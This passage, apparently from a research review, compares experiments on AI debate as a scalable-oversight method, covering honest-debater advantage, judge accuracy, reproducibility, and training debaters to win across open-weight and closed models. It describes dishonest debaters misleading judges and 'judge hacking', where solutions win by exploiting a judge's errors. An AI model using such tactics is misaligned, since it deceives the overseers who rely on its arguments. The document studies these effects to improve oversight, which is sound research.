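Switching models also changes many things besides persuasiveness. In the transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo quoted the story mostly word for word, while weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotations. The judge was told to distrust inexact quotations, so an honest debater that copied badly lost the evidence that should have won it the debate. Part of the slope between models may therefore reflect accurate copying, which could level off once a model copies without errors.

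The evidence from human judges comes almost entirely from comparisons between different models. People judged debates less accurately when the debater was Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 than when it was GPT-4-Turbo. Accuracy was similar for the two weaker debaters even though their ratings differed, so the results are clearer evidence that GPT-4-Turbo differs from the other two than that accuracy rises steadily with a debater's rating.

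Selecting for persuasiveness made no visible difference to human judges' accuracy. In the team's experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, which ranged from no selection to best-of-16, accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%. Each experiment used new questions, and the team changed prompts and word limits between experiments, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, the claim that selecting for persuasiveness helps the judge is based on results from model judges.

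### Can anyone repeat the experiment?

An appendix to the paper identifies its GPT-4-Turbo as gpt-4-1106-preview, the name under which OpenAI launched the model. If the forum user in *Deprecation notice* is right, this is one of the two previews no longer in service. GPT-3.5-Turbo is harder to trace because the appendix gives its name without a date. The tournament list specifies the version that could read 16,000 tokens at once, and Microsoft's *model retirements* page listed 30 April 2025 as the date a 16k version would leave its cloud service.

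Anthropic has retired both of its models. It retired Claude 1.3 and the rest of the Claude 1 family on 6 November 2024, according to AI Tools History Archive's *Anthropic Claude 1 and Instant models*, and Claude 2.1 on 21 July 2025, according to the same archive's *Anthropic Claude 2 and Sonnet 3 models*. On its *model deprecations* page, Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes away ones that researchers need for comparative studies. It has committed to keeping the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but it gives no date.

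Outsiders therefore cannot currently rerun the original tournament. Even if the models became available again, researchers would have to resolve a discrepancy over one GPT-3.5-Turbo debater, which is listed with critique-and-refinement in the entry list but with best-of-2 in the results. The code and prompts are public, so researchers can repeat the procedure with other models. To use only open-weight models, they would have to replace the debaters and also GPT-4-Turbo, which served as selector and judge. If the slope then changed, they would need further runs, changing one role at a time, to find out which replacement caused the change.

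## Does the trend hold on other tasks and with other model families?

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues adapted Khan and colleagues' prompts and followed the same procedure with other models and a wider range of questions. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to language models. One of their debaters was Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model from Google.

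### Nine tasks, three with a hidden text

| Task | Questions | Text hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| GPQA | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | None |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | None |
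| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | None |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | None |
| GSM8KQA | School mathematics, with short programs as answers | None |
| MMMU | College subjects, with images | None |

On the six tasks without a hidden text, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so any gap between the judge and the debaters has to come from knowledge or reasoning. We call these "visible tasks" because Kenton and colleagues' term for most of them, "closed", could be confused with closed models.

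In one BoolQ debate, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued over whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the article, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct meets another duct. The honest debater quoted this sentence to show that the two are separate structures. The dishonest debater quoted the same sentence to argue that the cystic duct must be part of the common bile duct. The checking program marked the dishonest debater's quotation as unverified because the debater had shortened it with an ellipsis.

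A judge with some knowledge of anatomy could have answered that question without the article. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models already know much more about BoolQ's subjects than about the stories in QuALITY, so hiding the text matters less on BoolQ. In GPQA-extractive, the hidden text explains why the correct answer is correct, which gives the honest debater most of its argument.

### Five debaters in one tournament

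To compare persuasiveness, Kenton and colleagues used five debaters. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 each generated one argument per debate, while the fifth debater was Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 selection. Each side wrote only an opening argument, without seeing the other's. Gemini Pro 1.5 then judged 512 matches between different debaters, split equally across the datasets. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so the comparison covers the eight text tasks.

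All five debaters, including Gemma 7B, did better when they argued for the correct answer. This is the earliest evidence in this line of work that an open-weight debater also has the advantage. Kenton and colleagues plot the ratings but do not list them, so the Gemma 7B result is better evidence that the advantage exists than of how large it is.

It was much less clear whether the advantage grew. On hidden-text tasks, it seemed to rise slightly with the aggregate rating, and judges were more accurate when stronger models debated. On visible tasks, the debaters had similar ratings, judge accuracy hardly differed between them, and the advantage showed no clear trend. In the conference version of their paper, Kenton and colleagues stated more firmly that the advantage grows only on hidden-text tasks.

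The tournament may have been too small to detect a modest trend. If 512 is the total number of debates, there were 64 for each text task and 192 across the three hidden-text tasks. Each debater would then have taken part in about 77 of those 192, arguing for the correct answer in roughly 38. A win rate of 70% over 38 debates has a standard error of about seven percentage points, or 77 points on Kenton and colleagues' rating scale. The advantage is the difference between two ratings with errors of that size, so noise could easily produce a slight rise across five debaters or hide one.

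### Why a hidden text makes the trend easier to see

Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on the debaters when the debaters have information the judges cannot get elsewhere. When a judge can see the same information as the debaters, it can work out many answers alone and will often give the same verdict whoever is debating.

The invented debaters X and Y from the rating example show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the judge already knows the answer to 80% of the questions and follows the debate only on the rest:

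| | Judge relies on the debate | Judge already knows 80% of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| X's lead over Y in aggregate rating | 96 points | 19 points |
| Judge accuracy when two copies of X debate | 76% | 95% |
| Judge accuracy when two copies of Y debate | 59% | 92% |

The debaters have not changed, but they now look almost equally persuasive, and judge accuracy is high with both. The same pattern appears in Kenton and colleagues' visible tasks, where arguing for the truth was especially easy but the debaters barely differed. The advantages in the right-hand column would be about 519 points for X and 418 for Y, so the more persuasive debater still has the larger advantage. But a relation between advantages and ratings would be hard to detect with a few hundred debates when the ratings are only 19 points apart. The lack of a clear trend on visible tasks is therefore weak evidence that the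 advantage stays the same.

The choice of judge made this problem worse. Gemini Pro 1.5 was at least as capable as every debater in the tournament, so their arguments could add little on visible tasks. Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini Pro 1.0, which is weaker than the two strongest debaters, and got broadly similar results.

Mistakes on visible tasks also seem to have different causes. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 logic puzzles, the judge had reasoned incorrectly. The honest debater had often already pointed out the flaw in the other side's case, though a more able one could have explained it more clearly. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most of the human judges' errors came after the honest debater chose poor quotations, which a better debater could have avoided.

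The 12 errors on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. Those cases are weak evidence on whether lies are harder to defend than the truth, because the "incorrect" answer was arguably right on one reading. Two errors came from weak arguments by the honest debater and two from an inattentive judge. Of the remaining two, one came from a logical error by the judge and the other from a question the judge could not settle without outside information.

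### What debate did for the four judges

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues varied the judge but used only Gemini Pro 1.5 as a debater, with best-of-4 selection and three rounds. The table compares each judge's accuracy after debate with its accuracy answering alone, without the hidden text.

| Judge | Hidden-text tasks | Visible text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
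| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for supervision. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. When they added six worked examples to its prompt, it failed to give usable answers after debates on three of the tasks, perhaps because the prompt had become too long. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so on visible tasks it was as capable as the debaters it was supervising.

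Debate therefore has either a small benefit or none on tasks without a hidden text. The GPT-3.5 result only just passes the usual 5% threshold, and with this many comparisons, it could be chance. Debate also did not differ significantly from answering alone on the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. Carro and colleagues describe their 2026 results as consistent with this mixed picture.

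Debate did better against consultancy, beating it on both hidden-text and visible-text tasks. Khan and colleagues had shown this only for QuALITY. But on hidden-text tasks, every judge was most accurate when it could read the text itself, so passing the information through two debaters still lost some of it.

Only a closed model debated in this part of the study, so Gemma 7B's poor result as a judge is not evidence against open-weight debaters. Gemma 7B is a weak judge, and a weak closed model might have judged just as badly.

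Kenton and colleagues also tested settings in which the model chooses its side. In open consultancy, a lone consultant argues for the answer it chooses. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it chooses and the other argues for the opposite answer. The researchers reused existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given by itself, rather than generating new arguments. The model's choice was right on 88% of questions on hidden-text tasks, 84% on visible-text tasks and 71% on the image task.

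Judges accepted a consultant's choice about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the choice, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. On hidden-text tasks, the consultant was right 88% of the time, so trusting it usually worked, and the added rejections of right choices made open debate less accurate overall than open consultancy. An opponent helps in the other 12% of cases, which matter most if the judge's verdicts are meant to correct the model's mistakes.

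### Selecting arguments from one model

The tournament included Gemini Pro 1.5 twice, once with a single argument and once with best-of-4 selection. This pair is the closest counterpart to Khan and colleagues' comparison of one model under different selection settings. Selection raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating, but in the main experiment it made no substantial difference to judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call the accuracy result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because they use selection as a stand-in for training.

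The later test is weaker than the earlier one because the selector had only four arguments to choose from instead of up to 32. Even if the trend were real, a small gain in persuasiveness would produce only a small gain in accuracy. Still, another team looked for the part of the 2024 finding that does not depend on comparing different models and did not find it.

Most other changes to the procedure also had little effect. Judges were no more accurate after three rounds than after one. Asking them to reason step by step either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges followed their own reasoning over better reasoning from the debaters.

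### Judges may favour their own family

Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than Kenton and colleagues expected from its general ability. The researchers suggest that this may be a form of self-preference, a model's tendency to prefer its own text. Here, the preference would extend to text from other models by the same developer.

Such a bias can distort the trend even if it doesn't change the advantage. If a judge underrates GPT-3.5 by the same number of points whichever answer it defends, the difference between its two ratings stays the same, but its aggregate rating falls. Suppose three debaters have aggregate ratings of −50, 0 and 50 and advantages of 100, 150 and 200 points. If the judge underrates the middle debater by 60 points, that debater moves to last place with an advantage of 150, and the advantage no longer rises steadily with aggregate rating. With only four base models,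 one misplaced model can have this effect.

The bias could also affect Gemma 7B, the open-weight debater. Google developed Gemma from the research and technology behind Gemini, and Gemma 7B did relatively better when Gemini Pro 1.0 was the judge. Part of its rating may therefore reflect its similarity to the judge rather than its skill in argument. An open-weight model from another developer would have been a more independent test.

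A simpler explanation for GPT-3.5's low rating is that it debates badly. Its versions also took the bottom five places in Khan and colleagues' tournament, where the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, came from the same developer. But most of its opponents there were much stronger models, so that result does not show how it should rank against Gemini Pro 1.0. Judging the same transcripts with models from several developers would separate the two explanations. Debates between two copies of one model would avoid the problem, because a preference for that model's style would help both sides equally.

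### A later test with more models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, followed Kenton and colleagues' design with a larger range of models, many of them closed. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. In their framework, the judge wins a debate if it picks the correct answer. If it picks the incorrect one, supervision has failed and the debaters' side wins. A debater's rating therefore measures how often its debates mislead judges, not how often it beats other debaters.

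They compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but the debaters' ratings stayed flat. The results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, the judge and debater ratings were both mostly flat.

Flat debater ratings mean that judges' accuracy did not change as debaters became more capable. Engels and colleagues expected this from the adversarial set-up, presumably because improvements on the two sides cancel out. They consider it promising, since a good judge might then stay reliable against very persuasive debaters. But the result is weaker than the one Khan and colleagues reported. If the honest debater's advantage grew with general ability, more capable debaters should have misled judges less often.

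The flat result on QuALITY is particularly hard to reconcile with the trend Khan and colleagues found, because they used the same dataset and the judge could not read the text. The two results do not directly contradict each other, since Khan and colleagues plotted accuracy against persuasiveness, while the flat result uses Chatbot Arena scores, which measure something broader. The earlier trend also depended heavily on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which debated and quoted poorly, and it may have levelled off among more capable models.

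### Task or model access?

Kenton and colleagues reproduced the honest side's advantage reported in 2024 with every debater, across models from two developers and on tasks with and without a hidden text. They reproduced the growth of that advantage only weakly, and only on hidden-text tasks. They conclude that Khan and colleagues' result may not generalise robustly beyond QuALITY.

The type of task explains this weakening better than access to the models does. The same five debaters argued before the same judge on both kinds of task, so whether a model's weights are public cannot explain why the trend was weaker on visible tasks. Four of the five debaters were also closed, so the trend faded among mostly closed models.

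Task type does not fully explain the difference from Khan and colleagues' results, since judge accuracy rose less than in their experiments even on hidden-text tasks. Gemma 7B might have contributed to that, but the debates were also shorter and there were far fewer debaters. Because Gemma 7B was the only open-weight model, the results also cannot show whether the advantage grows among open-weight models. If it had behaved differently from the other models, its small size would have been as good an explanation as its public weights.

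## What happens when one study runs debates on both open-weight and closed models?

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported debates between open-weight models and between closed models, all under the same protocol. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's verdicts in both closed pairings but in only one of three open-weight pairings. The closed models solved logic puzzles while the open-weight models wrote code, so this gap could reflect the different tasks rather than debate working better with closed models.

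### A debate without assigned sides

In this version of proposer-critic debate, the proposer and critic are copies of the same model. The critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. Both then write two rounds of speeches, without seeing the other's speech from the same round. A weaker model from the same developer reads the whole exchange and labels the solution correct or incorrect.

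The critic does not have to oppose the solution. Under the prompts, both participants can win together if the critic accepts a correct solution and lose together if it accepts a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues' open debate required opposition, but Elasky and colleagues dropped that requirement to make the comparison with consultancy fairer. Their consultants also defend their own solutions, so neither format makes a model argue for an answer it considers wrong.

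*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) doesn't assign sides to the debaters, so it measures whether debate helps a judge label solutions and doesn't measure the honest debater's advantage. Critics agreed with the proposer in 68% to 82% of the debates, depending on the pairing, so in most debates nobody argued for the other verdict. A reader of a post about the experiments objected that the format resembles an elaborate grading procedure more than a debate, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal accepted that it is not adversarial.

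### Three pairings gained and two did not

The coding task used 976 programming-competition problems from CodeContests+. A solution is correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic task used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and must produce the exact output for a new grid.

In the table, "solves alone" is the share of problems a model solves without help. The last column is the judge's macro-F1 after debate minus its macro-F1 after consultancy, in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval. Qwen models come from Alibaba and gpt-oss models from OpenAI. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters.

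| Debater | Judge | Weights | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Open | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Open | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Open | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
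| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |

The three large gains are statistically significant. For the other two pairings, the experiment would probably have detected a gain of more than three to five points, so debate may still have helped slightly.

Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Moving from consultancy to debate cut the share of verdicts that accepted a wrong solution by 7.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Opus. The share that rejected a correct solution changed by less than three points.

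The reader who questioned the format also suspected that the gains came from macro-F1's bias toward judges who use both labels equally often. Elasky and colleagues replied with the changes in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect solutions rejected. Random guessing scores 50% on average, whichever label the judge prefers. Balanced accuracy rose by 14.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing, 14.0 for Gemini and 13.1 for Opus. The changes for gpt-oss (+1.1) and the smaller Qwen pairing (−0.7) were not significant. The choice of measure therefore does not explain why debate helped some pairings and not others.

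### Is access to the weights the cause?

The larger Qwen pairing gained as much from debate as the Gemini pairing, so debate can help a judge when every model has open weights. It is harder to tell whether closed weights make a benefit more likely.

This study can't show whether closed and open-weight models differ, because no closed model wrote code and no open-weight model solved logic puzzles. Any difference between the groups could come from the task. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are much harder than the CodeContests+ coding problems. They also did not review any one model's reasoning on both tasks, so they cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the pairing.

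The gap in solve rates between debaters and judges also differed. The closed judges were 50 and 32 points below their debaters on the puzzles, while the open-weight judges were only 9 to 13 points below theirs on the coding problems. A judge that can rarely solve the problem may have more to learn from a critic.

The Qwen and Gemini gains may not be similar in size. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen judge a simpler prompt, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and they treat the smaller number as the safer estimate. They did not repeat the closed pairings with a simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too.

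The way debate helped does not follow the division between open and closed models either. When judges saw the critic's opening statement as well as the solution, the open-weight Qwen judge and the closed Gemini 3 Flash judge mostly became stricter, and their rates of accepting wrong solutions fell by 35.0 and 20.5 points respectively. Opus 4.5, also closed, had been too strict, and its main change was to accept correct solutions more often, by 33.3 points.

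Among the open-weight models, the gain from debate is largest with the larger Qwen as debater, smaller with gpt-oss and smallest with the smaller Qwen, which is also the order of their solve rates on code. More able debaters may make debate more useful, but the judges' solve rates fall in the same order, so the judges' ability could also explain the pattern. It could also be chance, since three pairings would match the order of the debaters' ability one time in six by chance alone.

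### A critic that labels better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the results with two conditions. The critic must label solutions better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them.

They first ruled out a simpler explanation, that a model's criticism might be useful just because models are often better at checking a solution than at writing one. The debaters were better at checking in all five pairings, including the two where debate did not help.

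The critic's lead over the judge does fit the results. The critics' scores below follow from the shares of right and wrong verdicts that Elasky and colleagues published for them.

| Pairing | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1 from the solution only | Critic's lead in points | Gain from debate in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.856 | 0.661 | +19 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.898 | 0.719 | +18 | +14.0 |
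| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.741 | 0.621 | +12 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.735 | 0.729 | +1 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.731 | 0.789 | −6 | +1.4 |

In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, labelled solutions more accurately when given only the solution than its critic did, a model six times its size. Debate may have failed here because the critic had little to add.

Elasky and colleagues tested the first condition more directly in a second experiment. They reused Qwen3.5-122B's debates and consultancies and changed only the judge. The judges were Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B, and there were two prompts. The simpler prompt left out instructions to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an independent check.

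| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9, not significant |

The score after debate hardly changed, but the benefit of debate fell from 14 points to about 2 because the judge became better at labelling without a critic. The task, the debaters and the availability of the weights stayed the same, yet the drop was nearly as large as the difference between the closed pairings and the open-weight pairings that did not benefit. A reader would therefore need to know how well each judge did alone before attributing a difference between two studies to closed models. Carro and colleagues, who tested both closed and open-weight judges, also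 found that the effect of debate varied by judge.

The link between the critic's lead and the gain is partly arithmetic. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score after seeing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. If judges end up about as accurate as the critic, the gain must roughly equal the critic's lead. Developers can still use the lead to predict whether adding a critic will help, and they can estimate it from a small set of problems with known answers.

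Adding a second speaker was not enough by itself to improve the results. Elasky and colleagues also replaced the critic with a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

### Did the judges check what the critic claimed?

To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code on an input. The table shows how often the judge had done so when its verdict was correct.

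| Pairing | Consultancy | Debate | Debate with only the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

Two coding problems illustrate the difference. The first asks for a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. Qwen3.5-122B wrote a program that rejected any s smaller than n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples in the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge rederived it, traced the program with n = 3 and s = 3, found that no three-node tree could have a sum below 5, and rejected the program.

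In the second problem, gpt-oss-120B wrote a program that printed 4 for the input 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misreported the program's output as 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly claimed that the program had a special case for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

It is still unclear whether checking matters in its own right, because the two pairings whose judges rarely checked were also the two whose critics had nothing better to offer. Showing that checking is necessary would require a judge that rarely checks paired with a clearly better critic, and none of the five pairings has both. The checking rates also come from a single model reviewer, which belongs to the same model family as one of the pairings, and no human verified its ratings.

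The later post gives more reason for doubt. The larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right, but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because a critic tends to be wrong on harder problems. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from judges approving the critic's verdict without really testing it. This is hard to reconcile with a 98% checking rate, though a judge may appear to check the verdict and still reach whatever conclusion the critic suggested.

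Elasky and colleagues describe the two-condition rule as a hypothesis that their results support. The study has only five pairings, so several other differences between the models could explain the results equally well.

The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, judges reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of the problems whether they saw only the opening or the full debate. These experiments therefore provide little evidence for Irving and colleagues' proposal that debate favours the truth because repeated questioning exposes lies.

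### The same open-weight models on mathematics

In June 2026, the researchers added competition mathematics for the three open-weight pairings, so the task can change while the models stay the same. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

| Pairing | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
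| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The researchers count both the larger Qwen pairing and gpt-oss as benefiting, which brings the total to five of eight combinations of pairing and task. Since gpt-oss did not gain significantly on code, open weights cannot have prevented a benefit there.

However, this count depends on comparing debate with consultancy. On mathematics, consultancy made all three judges less accurate than seeing only the solution, because one-sided defences led them to accept wrong answers. After debate, gpt-oss-20B was about as accurate as it had been with the solution alone, so the critic mostly undid the harm of the proposer's defence. Only the larger Qwen pairing did better with debate than with either consultancy or the solution alone. On code and logic, the choice of baseline matters less, because the three successful pairings beat both alternatives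 by at least 14 points.

Math problems with a single final answer are also a poor test of criticism. In the first version of the post, Elasky and colleagues reported that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on olympiad problems published only months earlier. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a critic who pointed out a real error in the reasoning could still mislead the judge.

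### An earlier comparison on the same tasks

A smaller experiment avoids confusing the effect of the task with that of the model type. Elasky and Nakasako, in a LessWrong post of February 2026, tested a closed pair of models and an open-weight pair on the same coding problems, from a cleaned version of the benchmark BigCodeBench, and the same logic puzzles, from ARC-AGI. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as the judge.

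The researchers tried two formats, one with a proposer and a critic and one with two proposers defending their own solutions. They ran each with and without best-of-4 selection of speeches. Across two tasks and two pairings, this made 16 conditions. Judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of them and about equally accurate in four. They were more accurate after debate in only one, by 5.1 points, when GPT-5-mini solved logic puzzles in the proposer-critic format with best-of-4.

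One win in 16 is too little to show that closed models do better, and selection had similar effects on both types. For the proposer-critic format, the next table shows how much more best-of-4 selection raised accuracy in debate than in consultancy, in percentage points. A negative number means that selection helped consultancy more.

| Pairing | Logic puzzles | Coding problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini / GPT-5-nano (closed) | +10.5 | −1.9 |
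| Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-4B (open-weight) | +8.8 | −2.3 |

All four differences are statistically significant. With both pairings, selecting better speeches favoured debate on the puzzles and consultancy on the coding problems. This is the most direct comparison of closed and open-weight debaters among these experiments.

Khan and colleagues found a contrast between selection in debate and selection in consultancy. The same contrast appears on the puzzles, with an open-weight debater and no text hidden from the judge. The similarity is limited because the models chose their own positions.

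The two pairings also differed greatly in ability. When two proposers worked on the same puzzle, both were right in 44% of rounds with GPT-5-mini but only 6% with Qwen3-8B. Selection had similar effects despite this difference.

The coding results are less trustworthy. In the two-proposer format, the GPT-5 judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after debate and 39% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought a judge who sees two confident opponents assumes one must be right. Three months later, Elasky and colleagues blamed the benchmark instead. A new review had flagged faults such as ambiguous instructions or broken tests in 646 of the original 1,140 problems, so a judge could accept sound code and still be marked wrong. The puzzles avoid this problem because each has one correct grid.

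### Selecting solutions instead of verdicts

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used an open-weight debater to study whether debate leads to better solutions, regardless of how it affects the judge's accuracy. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open-weight model judged every combination. They then used best-of-N to select the solutions the judge scored highest, which previews the effects of training with less compute. The critic had to attack every solution and could not concede, so this format is more adversarial than Elasky and colleagues' version.

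With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, selecting the programs the judge rated highest lowered the chance that a selected program was correct. This is judge hacking, in which a solution wins by exploiting the judge's errors. Adding a critic removed this effect on programming problems. Also selecting the strongest critiques made no clear difference to accuracy.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, another closed model, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight one, and report similar broad patterns across several debaters and judges. They plot the GLM-5.2 results but don't give the numbers. The main experiments also used only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet 4.6 solved them between 5% and 60% of the time. Those questions may have been much easier or harder for GLM-5.2, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether open weights make a difference.

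## Do debaters trained to win give the same result on open-weight and closed models?

A model prompted to debate argues with the habits its developer has already trained into it. Training it to win is a harder test of the honest debater's advantage, because a model rewarded only for persuading the judge will drop any habit that makes it lose debates. For example, a debater that concedes when it has to defend a wrong answer should soon stop conceding. If the honest debater's advantage comes from such concessions, training should shrink it. If lies really are harder to defend, the advantage should survive training and might grow.

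Outside researchers can run this test in full only on open-weight models, so the main studies of trained closed debaters come from Anthropic (2023) and Google DeepMind (2026), which own the models they tested. Researchers outside those companies trained open-weight debaters in 2024 and 2026.

### Anthropic trains Claude 2 to debate

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters and a judge that all started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, a closed Anthropic model. The debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each side wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

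Radhakrishnan trained the debaters with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the well-rewarded ones become more likely. The same model argued for both answers. The reward for each argument was the judge's score for its answer minus the judge's score for the other answer, so one side gained what the other lost. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers to a pool of 1,586 questions, then tested the models on 500 new questions.

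Training made the debaters more persuasive, and best-of-N selection raised their ratings further. The judge's accuracy also improved, from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, although it had trained on the same questions. These figures average over debaters of all strengths, so the gain comes from training the judge. At a given stage of the judge's training, its accuracy did not clearly rise with the debaters' rating. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were not capable enough. Any rise may also have been too small to detect, because an accuracy of 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points.

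Radhakrishnan also calculated separate ratings for the honest and the dishonest side, and the difference between them is the honest-debater advantage. The ratings appear only in graphs, without numbers. When one debater was stronger, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether that was the honest or the dishonest one, though less so after the judge was trained.

### Llama 3 learns from self-play

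In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found the same trend with an open-weight debater. They started from a version of Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, that could read a whole story at once.

The open-weight debater first learned to imitate existing debates. Of the 2,574 speeches it trained on, 564 came from the human debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiments and 2,010 came from Khan and colleagues' strongest GPT-4-Turbo debater. Since 78% of these examples came from a closed model, part of the debater's skill in argument may come from that model too.

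Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and fine-tuned it on human verdicts through OpenAI's service. Without fine-tuning, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argued for the correct answer in only half of the cases, and its stated probabilities were overconfident.

The debater then trained against copies of itself. At each of its two turns, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each, producing four finished debates. Each speech at the second turn was rewarded with the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer. Each opening speech was rewarded with the average of that confidence over the two debates that followed from it.

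Arnesen and colleagues used these scores in a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of texts so that it becomes more likely to write the better one. Standard DPO uses only which speech was better. Their variant also uses how much better it was. If two speeches leave the judge with confidence C₁ and C₂ in the debater's answer, training aims for this probability that the first is the better speech:

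target probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (C₁ − C₂)))

The target is 80% when the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, but 52% when they are 0.61 and 0.60, so a trivial difference in confidence hardly affects the model. In each of two training rounds, the team added 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and did not change the model's original weights.

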